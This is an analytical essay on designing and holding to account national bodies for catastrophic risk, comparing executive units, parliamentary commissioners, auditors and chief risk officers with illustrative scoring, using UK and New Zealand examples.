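Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, distinguishes five meanings of "accountability" and argues that an organisation works badly when people hold it to several of them at once, a problem Koppell calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". The paper's example is ICANN, which administers the internet's address directory. Its leaders faced conflicting expectations throughout its first four years.

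A central risk body could easily have the same problem. It might rank a food reserve for a volcanic winter first, while ministers want it to work on cyber attacks and voters worry about floods.

| Meaning | Question | What it would require here |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did the body reveal the facts about its performance? | Publish the ranking, including any mistakes in it |
| Liability | Did it face consequences for its performance? | Lose money or staff if the ranking was careless |
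| Controllability | Did it do what its superiors wanted? | Work on cyber attacks |
| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? | Cover volcanic winter, if the statute includes every risk that could kill a tenth of humanity |
| Responsiveness | Did it meet the public's needs or demands? | Give more attention to floods |

No head of the body could satisfy everyone, but the law can reduce the conflict by specifying which expectation applies to which part of the work. For example, ministers could ask for extra studies, but the law would set the minimum coverage. Public opinion could influence the moral weights, but not the estimates.

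### Two chains

Responsibility is divided most clearly when the central risk body answers for its assessments and ministers answer for what they do with them. Within the body, analysts answer to the head, who answers to a parliamentary committee with its own expert advisers. The committee can ask why the body left out a risk, or whether the evidence supported a figure. It can demand a correction or, after serious neglect, recommend removing the head, but it shouldn't be able to punish the head for a sound estimate that embarrassed someone.

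In the second chain, officials answer to their minister, the minister to Parliament, and MPs to voters. The minister has to defend the moral weights, the decision to accept or reject each recommendation, and the department's progress on the accepted ones.

Suppose the body puts the annual chance of a pandemic at 1 in 50 and recommends a £200m programme. The minister declines, and a pandemic begins three years later. The body must show that its estimate was reasonable at the time, and the minister must justify declining given that estimate. If the body had estimated 1 in 5,000 and ignored good evidence, it would deserve most of the blame. An inquiry could decide who was at fault only if it had the dated assessment and the minister's written reply.

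Real decisions are harder to trace, because many people contribute to them and some leave before the results appear. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct is often a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In Britain, Pat McFadden made the annual statement on resilience in July 2025 as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. A year later the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister made it, according to Defence Online (2026). Jarvis answered MPs' questions about the expert panels in April 2026, but by June Angela Eagle, who had recently worked at the environment department, was answering for the Cabinet Office. These changes are not improper, but they mean that a minister can often say truthfully that a predecessor made the promise.

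### Blame without power

In March 2009, after months of tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, the country's commission on major risks met there. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for giving residents false reassurance, and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. The commission could only advise, and had no power to evacuate the city or strengthen its buildings.

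Advisers who expect to be punished far more for failing to warn of a disaster than for a false alarm will probably warn too often. If the penalty is 100 for a missed disaster and 1 for a false alarm, an adviser does better by warning whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1 per cent, however much the precautions would cost everyone else.

Ministers can also use advisers to deflect responsibility for their own decisions. In spring 2020 British ministers said they were "following the science", although scientists could only estimate infections and had no special authority to weigh deaths against lost schooling. The government's scientific advisory group didn't publish its minutes until late May, so for the first two months of lockdown the public couldn't properly compare the government's decisions with the advice it received.

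Departments might also shift responsibility to a new body. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official in charge of civil contingencies, told the National Resilience Committee that if the government created a separate local structure for emergency planning, "people would simply pass on their responsibilities" to it (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He was defending a system he helps to run, but the incentive he described is real.

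The best protection is to give a body only the duties it has the power to fulfil. A body that can only advise should have a duty to warn, and should answer for whether its warnings were clear and well founded. A body should have a duty to "ensure" that the country is prepared only if it can reject a department's plan. Ministers should reply to the body's advice under their own names, which would make it harder for them to claim later that the experts had decided.

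### Five devices

| Device | Who has to explain | What can follow | Easy way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsible official | One person, to a superior or a committee | Dismissal | Name someone too junior to change anything |
| Annual statement | A minister, to Parliament | Hostile questions | List activities instead of results |
| Audit | A department, to auditors and Parliament | A critical report | Accept the finding, then delay |
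| Comply or explain | Whoever rejects the advice | A refusal that critics can quote | Give a vague reason |
| Published progress | Whoever accepted the recommendation | Visibly missed deadlines | Define "finished" generously |

Naming one official gives outsiders somebody to question, but it can be unfair, because the person at the top may have had little to do with the failure. It works best for a specific task, since nobody can fairly answer alone for a goal as broad as "national resilience". For example, an official with a budget and authority over several departments can fairly answer for delivering a tested plan for blocked sunlight by June 2028.

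"Comply or explain" became well known through British company law and practice. Since the early 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a code on how boards should work or say why they don't. The economists Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found in 2010 that compliance had risen, but that companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations. A minister could also give a standard explanation, such as "robust arrangements are already in place".

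In a useful explanation, the minister would state which estimate or value judgement they dispute, what the government will do instead, and by when. The British government's explanation for not creating the statutory body recommended by the Covid inquiry was fairly good by this standard, because it promised expert panels by a fixed date. Because the government had set a date, outsiders could see that the substitute was late when the full programme wasn't in place by then.

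The annual statement gives Parliament a regular chance to ask questions, but MPs need time to prepare them. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, shows that McFadden addressed the House on the day the government published a new action plan, its analysis of chronic risks, a report on biological security and an update on the Covid inquiry, so few members could have read all four before questions began.

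The discussion also drifted off topic. According to Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, one critic in Parliament raised inheritance tax on farms, government borrowing costs and trade union law. The same critic complained, more relevantly, that McFadden couldn't say whether the government was making a particular contingency plan.

The government could publish the documents two weeks earlier and let a select committee question the minister at length. In a July 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer asked for something close to this: a law requiring annual reports on preparedness, committees in both Houses to examine them, and an independent monitor like the Climate Change Committee to mark "the Government's homework".

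### What "closed" means

A public tracker lets people follow a recommendation after ministers stop publicising it, but its status labels have to be reliable. The UK Government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked two of the inquiry's ten recommendations as "closed", meaning fully implemented, when the government had fully followed neither.

One of the two called for regular reports to the legislature. The government closed it after McFadden made a statement and the government promised to make one every year. But the duty recurs, and closing the entry removes a reminder that the next report is due. It would be better to keep the entry open and show the date of the next report.

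The label "open" was no clearer than "closed", which in practice seems to have meant that the government had done what it intended to do. "Open" could mean anything from steady progress to outright refusal. The recommendation for a statutory body stayed open after ministers had decided against one, as did the recommendation for a single UK-wide emergency strategy, which the government thought would be unwieldy. The government argued that its published action plan, its internal plans for each catastrophic risk and its classified risk assessment together covered everything the inquiry wanted. Outsiders can't check this claim because they can read only the action plan in full.

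Comparing the government's promises with what happened is more informative. The July 2025 update contained many dates, and the Cabinet Office reported on progress a year later.

| Promise | Promised date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on people who are vulnerable in a crisis | Autumn 2025 | Issued in November 2025 |
| Pandemic preparedness strategy | Autumn 2025 | Published in March 2026 |
| Expectations for lead departments | End of 2025 | Not out when the progress report appeared in July 2026; published on 26 November 2026 |
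| Expert panels begin work | April 2026 | Only a pilot by July 2026 |
| Report on the Pegasus pandemic exercise | Up to 12 months after the exercise, which was due to end in November 2025 | Planned for "winter 2026" |

Only the first clearly arrived on time. A strategy that is a few months late may be better for the extra time. The timing of Pegasus is more awkward because its early findings influenced the March strategy, but the government plans to publish the full report many months after the strategy. Until then, readers can't tell whether the strategy addresses the worst problems officials found.

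The department responsible for a recommendation shouldn't decide when to close it. A select committee could make that decision after checking the evidence. The tracker should separately record whether the government accepted, replaced or rejected the recommendation, and keep the original deadline visible after ministers set a new one.

### Judging a disaster that doesn't happen

It is much harder to judge whether this activity makes anyone safer. Suppose a programme is meant to halve the annual chance of a pandemic from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a pandemic is about 82 per cent if the programme has no effect and 90 per cent if it works. Someone who initially gave the programme even odds of working should be only about 53 per cent confident in it after ten such years. If the programme were instead meant to halve a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of nuclear winter, ten years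 without one would raise their confidence to just 50.1 per cent.

A disaster doesn't prove that the body did badly either, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Parliament has to judge the work itself, and it can start with forecasts of more ordinary events. Analysts are well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones:

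**Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the body gives each of ten possible fuel disruptions a 20 per cent chance and two occur. The body would score 0.16, an analyst who had ruled out all ten would score 0.20, and one who had given each a 50 per cent chance would score 0.25.

Good forecasting scores are evidence that the analysts weigh information carefully. They are much weaker evidence that the analysts can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 one, because checking that directly would take thousands of forecasts. A committee should also make sure the body doesn't improve its average score by choosing easy questions.

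Exercises and small emergencies can test parts of a plan for a larger disaster. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office sent two storm alerts to roughly 500,000 people, using a system it would also need in a much worse emergency. Hargreaves told the Lords that people had once doubted whether the government would ever use these alerts, but one in six had now received one in a life-threatening situation. Eagle added that it would be better "if we never used it". The number of alerts is a poor measure of success, because more alerts can mean more emergencies. A better measure is the share of people in the danger area who received the alert in time and knew what to do.

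Reviewers can also compare a plan's assumptions with local records. Eagle recalled that during Covid-19 central government expected 8,000 or 9,000 people on the Wirral, in north-west England, to need to shield at home. The real figure was three or four times as high. A reviewer with access to local records might have found much of that error before the pandemic and failed the plan, even if it was complete on paper.

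A committee can also ask what share of the lessons from the last exercise departments have implemented, and whether anyone has tested the changes. The Cabinet Office keeps its assessment of 23 response capabilities internal, but ministers could tell Parliament how many fell short without saying which.

Any of these measures can mislead once people's careers depend on it. The RSA (2021), a British charity, warns that proxies such as hospital waiting times can lead organisations to meet the target without serving its purpose. Officials will design easier exercises if a committee punishes them for poor results. Bovens similarly argues that controls against misconduct can become so strict that organisations stop learning. Officials should therefore be able to fail an exercise without penalty, but face consequences for hiding the results or not fixing the faults it exposed before the next one.

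### Whose values the experts apply

A body could forecast well, finish its plans and still impose values that few people share. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that this has happened in the academic study of existential risk. They think its most influential approach combines three uncommon views: total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible total well-being; transhumanism, which values moving beyond present human biology; and strong longtermism, which can put the far future ahead of people alive today.

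Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. They accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object that a small and powerful group shouldn't settle questions that affect everyone, and that technical definitions can conceal the group's values.

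Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which has been criticised, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. This would put a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. If a statute told a central risk body to protect humanity's "potential", the body's staff would have to decide what that meant. The 2022 American law on catastrophic risk avoids this problem by limiting existential risk to extinction.

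Experts and the public may also differ in which risks they tolerate. Suppose that reading every biologist's private messages would halve the chance of an engineered pandemic. A pandemic specialist might think that worthwhile, while many voters would refuse. Cremer and Kemp worry that the fear of catastrophe could be used to justify dangerous measures, and a body with a mandate to pursue only one goal would be especially prone to this.

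The objection is weaker where the priority doesn't depend on unusual values. People with very different moral views want to avoid a famine next year, and planning for one can look worthwhile without counting future lives. The body could publish its ranking with and without future generations. The dispute about longtermism matters in practice only where the two rankings differ, and there elected politicians should decide, preferably after the public has had a say.

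A citizens' assembly is one way to arrange that. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the question for several days and make recommendations. In 2020 Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people at the request of six House of Commons committees to consider how Britain should reach net zero emissions. An assembly would be well suited to deciding how much privacy people should give up to reduce the chance of an engineered virus, though it couldn't estimate that chance.

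The political scientist Graham Smith argues that offices for future generations would be more legitimate, and therefore more effective, if they involved randomly selected citizens. Such an office can look like an unelected guardian that overrules living voters, which makes it easier for politicians to attack. Smith's argument is plausible, since a commissioner could cite the considered views of ordinary people as well as those of experts. But citizen involvement might not have saved the Hungarian commissioner from a government with enough votes to rewrite the constitution.

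Assemblies have their own weaknesses. The organisers choose the question and the witnesses, and voters can't remove members who make bad decisions. Politicians can also ignore an assembly's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on those of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them. Comply or explain should therefore apply to an assembly's recommendations as well as the experts'.

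### People not yet born

By Bovens's definition, nobody can be accountable to people who don't exist yet, because they can't ask questions or impose consequences. Many of them will be able to judge a decision only after the people who made it have died.

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two models of who may hold the powerful to account: the people who entrusted them with power (delegation) or the people their actions affect (participation). Future generations have no claim under the delegation model, because they have not entrusted today's ministers with anything. They have a very strong claim under the participation model but no way to exercise it.

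A commissioner or an assembly can stand in for future generations, but the stand-in has unusual freedom because the people represented can never object. One commissioner might say that the people of 2150 will want cities on Mars, and another that they will want more wilderness. Limiting the role to interests that almost anyone would have, such as enough food and the chance to reverse earlier mistakes, would be safer. The stand-in would still have to answer to a living forum, such as Parliament.

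Some evidence suggests that people can take the future more seriously if someone asks them to. In 2015 researchers working with the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its future as if they were living there in 2060. These groups proposed more ambitious long-term plans than residents who spoke for themselves. The experiment was small and couldn't show whether the groups had correctly guessed what people in 2060 would want.

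Parliament could also keep a public record of every refusal to act on a possible catastrophe, with the minister's reasons, and have a committee review each refusal after twenty years. Someone who was ten at the time of the refusal would be 30 by then and could sit on the committee, having seen the results, and many of the ministers would still be alive to answer its questions.

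## Comparing the designs when the criteria conflict

A committee that reviews a minister's refusal twenty years later can be completely frank, but its review comes too late to change the decision. A unit in the prime minister's department might have changed it at the time, if the prime minister had been willing to listen. A single body can hardly offer both complete frankness and timely influence, so a government has to accept one weakness or set up more than one body.

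Boyd and Wilson compared eight options for New Zealand in 2021, using the seven features they wanted.

| Option | Verdict on the seven features | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Lacks transparency and needs more long-term foresight | Close to the top, and deals with every ministry | Ministers could use it for political ends |
| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | "Could satisfy the required features by design" | Independent advice and wide powers | Government could ignore it |
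| Parliamentary select committee | Too political to work alone, and may lack foresight | Likely to last, and can hold inquiries | Parliament has made too little use of experts |
| Commission, like the one for climate change | Not central enough, and may lack accountability | Independent advice | Government could ignore it, and it might struggle to cover every subject |
| Team under the chief science adviser | Not central enough, and may lack accountability | Specialists in uncertain decisions could help every ministry | Its work can change with the adviser or the government |
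| Ministry for the Future | Not central enough, and doesn't cut across departments | The most expertise in one place | Its minister could restrict it |
| Auditor-General | Needs more long-term foresight, and may adapt slowly | Already exists and is apolitical | Risk would compete with other work |
| Futures advisers in every agency | Not central enough, and somebody else must rank the risks | Makes use of existing expertise | Familiar problems could crowd out new ones |

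They chose the commissioner, who would work with a select committee. They argued that a new office would have no old habits to overcome and could concentrate on extreme risks alone. But they conceded that other structures in the table could work if designed with the seven features.

That concession weakens their conclusion, because the comparison favours the commissioner. Boyd and Wilson judge the prime minister's risk team on its secret register and the science adviser's office on a series of reports that stopped, but they judge the commissioner on what a good law could create. They mention that governments have sometimes ignored the environment commissioner, but this doesn't affect their verdict. They also list being outside the core of government as a drawback of both the commissioner and the commission, yet mark only the commission as "not sufficiently central".

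A good law could also improve several of the other options, for instance by requiring the prime minister's risk team to publish its assessments and by protecting the team's head from dismissal. A new commissioner's office would also develop its own habits within a decade or so.

Boyd and Wilson reasonably reply that governments can disable bodies inside the executive even when the law protects them. They cite New Zealand's Public Health Advisory Committee, which they say became powerless under a National government. But they also want the new body to be close to both the prime minister and Parliament, and their preferred pair is close only to Parliament.

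### Scoring the main designs

The scores below run from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They are illustrative, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably change many of them by a point. "Closeness" means access to secret information and a chance to influence ministers before they decide.

| Design | Closeness | Independence | Transparency | Adaptiveness | Accountability | Total | A reason for its lowest score |
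|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive unit | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | The White House left its pandemic office almost empty |
| Ministry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | A Danish prime minister can merge ministries without a law |
| Parliamentary commissioner | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | New Zealand ministers rejected advice on planting trees to offset emissions |
| Auditor-general | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Auditors usually need an existing standard to audit against |
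| Statutory commission | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | New Zealand rejected its commission's methane advice |
| Chief risk officer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | The officer would mostly challenge departments in private |

Britain hasn't created a chief risk officer, so the assessment in that row relies on proposals and may be too favourable. Boyd and Wilson's assessment of the commissioner may also be too favourable.

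With equal weights, the commissioner beats the executive unit by 11 to 9. If closeness has a weight of w and every other criterion has a weight of 1, the totals are:

**Unit = 3w + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 3w + 6**

**Commissioner = w + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = w + 10**

The unit leads when 3w + 6 > w + 10, or w > 2, so closeness has to count more than twice as much as each of the other criteria. That weight would be sensible for a body whose main job is to coordinate departments or influence their budgets, but strange for one that checks whether their plans are any good.

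The result also depends on which criteria count as separate. Independence and transparency overlap, because a body that can publish without permission is harder to control. If they counted as one criterion, the unit and the commissioner would tie at 8. Boyd and Wilson's own list in effect counts closeness twice, because it separates centralising information from coordinating departments, and both depend heavily on closeness. Scoring closeness twice would also produce a tie, at 12.

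The commissioner's two-point lead is weak evidence for that design. A law requiring the unit to publish its assessments could raise the unit's transparency score from 1 to 3, which would tie the two designs at 11.

### When adding the scores is wrong

Adding scores makes sense only if a strength can make up for a weakness, which it sometimes can. For example, regular publication partly makes up for weak job protection, because journalists may notice when a report doesn't appear.

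A warning helps only if it is honest and ministers act on it. Suppose a unit has a 30 per cent chance of reporting an unwelcome risk honestly, and ministers have a 90 per cent chance of acting on an honest report. For a commissioner, the two figures are reversed. Either way, the chance of an honest warning that leads to action is 27 per cent. A body with a 60 per cent chance at each stage would do better, at 36 per cent, even though the two percentages add up to 120 in all three cases.

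A weakest-link rule is the extreme version of this and rates each design by its lowest score. All six designs then score 1, so the rule can't choose between them, but the lowest scores do show what needs fixing. The unit scores 1 for independence and transparency because ministers can soften its warning or keep it private. The commissioner scores 1 for closeness because, although everybody can read the warning, ministers may already have decided. Better access to ministers would raise the commissioner's lowest score, but more independence would not. The unit would need to improve on both independence and transparency.

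The tied designs also differ in what happens after a failure. If ministers ignore a published warning about food reserves, the next government can still use it, whereas it may never learn of a private warning that they suppressed. This favours the commissioner for slow projects, but a private conversation with the prime minister is probably more useful when ministers will settle a budget tomorrow.

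The weakest-link rule is too strict to use alone, because a body that scored 1 on closeness and 3 on everything else would rank no higher than one that scored 1 throughout. A better rule would set a minimum for each criterion and add up the scores of the designs that meet every minimum. None of the six designs meets a minimum of 2 on every criterion.

### A central unit with a parliamentary watchdog

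If a country had both a central unit and a commissioner, and the pair were given the better of their two scores on each criterion, it would score 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 13 with no score below 2.

This is too optimistic, because an independent commissioner doesn't make the unit's ranking independent. The unit's staff still write it under a prime minister who can move them, and the commissioner can only find mistakes afterwards. If independence scores 2, the total is 12. If the two bodies can also blame each other for a risk they both missed, accountability might fall to 1. The total would then be 11, the same as for the commissioner alone, and the pair would again fail the minimum. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a clear division of work, in which the unit ranks risks and coordinates departments while the commissioner only checks.

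New Zealand already has a central risk team, so adding a commissioner would create this pair. In April 2026, Boyd and Wilson similarly described a "third line of defence" that the government could add while changing how it ran the national resilience system. They suggested that a commissioner or a chief risk officer could do the job.

A chief risk officer and a commissioner aren't interchangeable. The officer is the second line of defence, which provides oversight, and the third line provides audit. CSER calls the distinction between these lines fundamental. An officer who served as both would be auditing their own oversight, so New Zealand would do better to give the auditing to a commissioner.

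### A chief risk officer with an outside auditor

Taking the higher score on each criterion from a chief risk officer and an auditor-general gives 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2, a total of 12. The officer can reject a weak plan before a disaster, and the auditor can tell the public if the officer approved a bad one.

Ord designed the auditing institute to be both useful and independent. Its staff would include former civil servants, so that its recommendations were practical. It could also raise its own money, which would protect it from a hostile finance minister but could create a conflict of interest. For example, if the institute took donations from an AI company, it would have a reason to criticize the AI risk plan less.

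The chief risk officer would also have to carry out the institute's recommendations. If the institute recommended a faster test for new viruses and the officer made the health department buy it, the institute would later have to audit the result of its own advice. An auditor can reduce this problem by reporting that a plan lacks a fast enough test and leaving the choice of test to the department. Making the institute answer to Parliament, as James Ginns suggested, would also stop it depending on the officer it audits.

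### What pairing fixes and what it costs

| Conflict | What happens with two bodies |
|---|---|
| Influence or freedom to criticise | Mostly solved, because one body advises in private and the other criticises in public |
| Frank discussion or openness | Eased, because officials can discuss ideas privately while the watchdog publishes its findings |
| Secrecy or openness | Remains, because the watchdog can't explain findings that rely on secret files |
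| Long commitments or quick changes | Remains, because somebody must still decide when to abandon a project |
| Expert estimates or public values | Remains, because an auditor has no better claim than a unit to decide what a life abroad is worth |
| Outside checks or one responsible person | Gets worse, unless the law separates the two bodies' duties |

A minister who is reluctant to act can also use disagreement between the two bodies as an excuse. If the unit put the annual chance of nuclear winter at 1 in 1,000 and the watchdog put it at 1 in 10,000, a minister who didn't want to pay for a food reserve would quote the watchdog. The law could require the two bodies to explain the difference in a joint publication, so that readers could see whether it came from new evidence or from different assumptions, such as how often a crisis turns into a war.

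Ord estimates that the outside auditing institute would cost about as much as the chief risk officer's office. Adding it would therefore roughly double the cost of supervision, but the total of about £2m a year is tiny for a national government.

The demands on specialists' time are more serious. If two reviewers each took up three weeks of a six-person biosecurity team's time every year, the team would lose about an eighth of its working year to answering questions, many of them the same. The reviewers could share documents, and the watchdog could examine two plans a year in depth instead of all of them. But the watchdog should have enough money to develop some scenarios of its own. If it used only the unit's scenarios, it would repeat the unit's work and would be unlikely to find what the unit had missed.

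Britain already has a lot of duplication. In its November 2026 report, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee counted dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in the title, and found that most aren't connected to each other. The committee proposed a Chief Resilience Officer, a dedicated cabinet minister and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. The announcement of the report, UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), also lists a single national strategy with measurable objectives among the proposals.

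This combination would score well on closeness, and a prime minister who made the statement in person would find it difficult to blame a junior colleague. But it would do little for independence, because all of the new posts are inside government. The committee also wants regular publication of how Britain performs against the seven NATO requirements for civil preparedness, which include energy, food and water, and coping with mass casualties. An existing auditor could check those results without a new organisation, although the requirements were not designed for a volcanic winter.

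A government could also divide the estimating among several groups, which a minister would find much harder to influence than one. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which independent teams build their own models and a central body combines the results.

The workshop also identified a conflict that this arrangement doesn't remove. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to play down the risks of their systems, but an assessment that excludes developers may lose legitimacy and information. A central body could collect evidence from them but give them no vote on the final estimate. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it works only if developers hand over the evidence.

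### Small countries and large ones

Boyd and Wilson think their solutions will probably apply to many other high-income democracies. Their list of problems may apply more widely than their choice of government body.

For a small country, staffing two bodies is a bigger problem than funding them. If Ord's two supervisory bodies cost the same everywhere, they would cost about 3p per person a year in Britain and 38p in New Zealand, which both countries could afford. But New Zealand has few organisations that study the distant future, so a unit and a watchdog would compete for the same few experts on nuclear winter or engineered viruses. An expert who had helped to write a plan also couldn't then audit it. A small country might do better to put a few risk specialists in its existing audit office, or to appoint a commissioner who mainly borrows experts from abroad.

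Some small countries can also use a risk assessment made by others. Boyd (2026), in *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk*, describes a European Commission catalogue of 47 risks that covers the protections in place and those still needed. A small EU member could start from this catalogue and spend its staff time checking national plans.

Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, suggest that New Zealand and Australia could run an agency together. A joint agency could recruit from a much larger pool of experts, but it would answer to two governments whose interests might diverge in a disaster, for example if both needed the same shipment of fuel. Sharing scenarios and specialists while keeping a separate watchdog in each country would avoid most of that problem.

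Geography could also change the weights. Boyd reports that, in Covid-19 research with Wilson, better preparedness predicted fewer excess deaths in non-island countries, while the duration of border controls mattered most for islands. A head of government has to decide quickly whether to close a border, so an island might give more weight to closeness to the head of government. But these are correlations from one pandemic, and closing a border wouldn't help with a volcanic winter.

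### Presidents, parliaments and party majorities

In a presidential system, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, so the president's opponents may control the legislature. If they do, they have a strong reason to fund a watchdog and publicise its findings. An executive unit is more vulnerable, and after what happened to the White House pandemic office, someone might score it 0 for independence in the United States. The weakest-link rule would then favour an office of the legislature by 1 to 0.

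In a parliamentary system, a watchdog may have to report to a committee with a government majority, so its independence might score 2 instead of 3. But a prime minister who accepts its advice can usually get the necessary law passed, whereas an American president may fail. The commissioner would still score higher than the unit, 10 to 9, but the unit would now score higher if closeness had more than 1.5 times the weight of each other criterion.

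A coalition government may find it harder to abolish a watchdog, because one partner can object, but the watchdog might also struggle to get every partner to agree to an expensive project. Countries where one party usually governs alone have more reason to protect the watchdog with a fixed term and a guaranteed budget.

### Trust in government and in scientists

Independence and transparency are worth more where people distrust the government, because preparing for a disaster often requires their cooperation. A household that thinks ministers are exaggerating may not store water, and one that thinks they are hiding something may ignore an all-clear. The National Resilience Committee says trust in Britain's central government is "at a low ebb" and believes people would respond to more openness with trust rather than alarm. If so, a published assessment from a commissioner would be more useful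 in Britain than the same assessment from a unit close to the prime minister.

Where people trust the government, a central unit may be able to do more without an outside body to vouch for it. But trust doesn't improve the unit's plans, and a trusted government may face fewer awkward questions about them. Someone still needs to check the plans, even if few voters demand it.

Distrust of scientists is a different problem. In their New Zealand survey, Kerr and colleagues found that 66 per cent of people supported specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war, with little difference between the political left and right. Trust in scientists was the most consistent predictor of support. This is a correlation, so increasing trust in scientists wouldn't necessarily increase support for the plans. But it suggests that a board of professors would have trouble persuading people who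 distrust scientists.

Kerr and colleagues recommend involving other people whom the public trusts, such as Māori tribal leaders, community representatives and politicians from different parties. This recommendation is a better argument for adding a cross-party select committee to the commissioner than anything in Boyd and Wilson's original table. An opposition MP who has questioned the experts and accepted their answer may convince voters who wouldn't read the experts' report.
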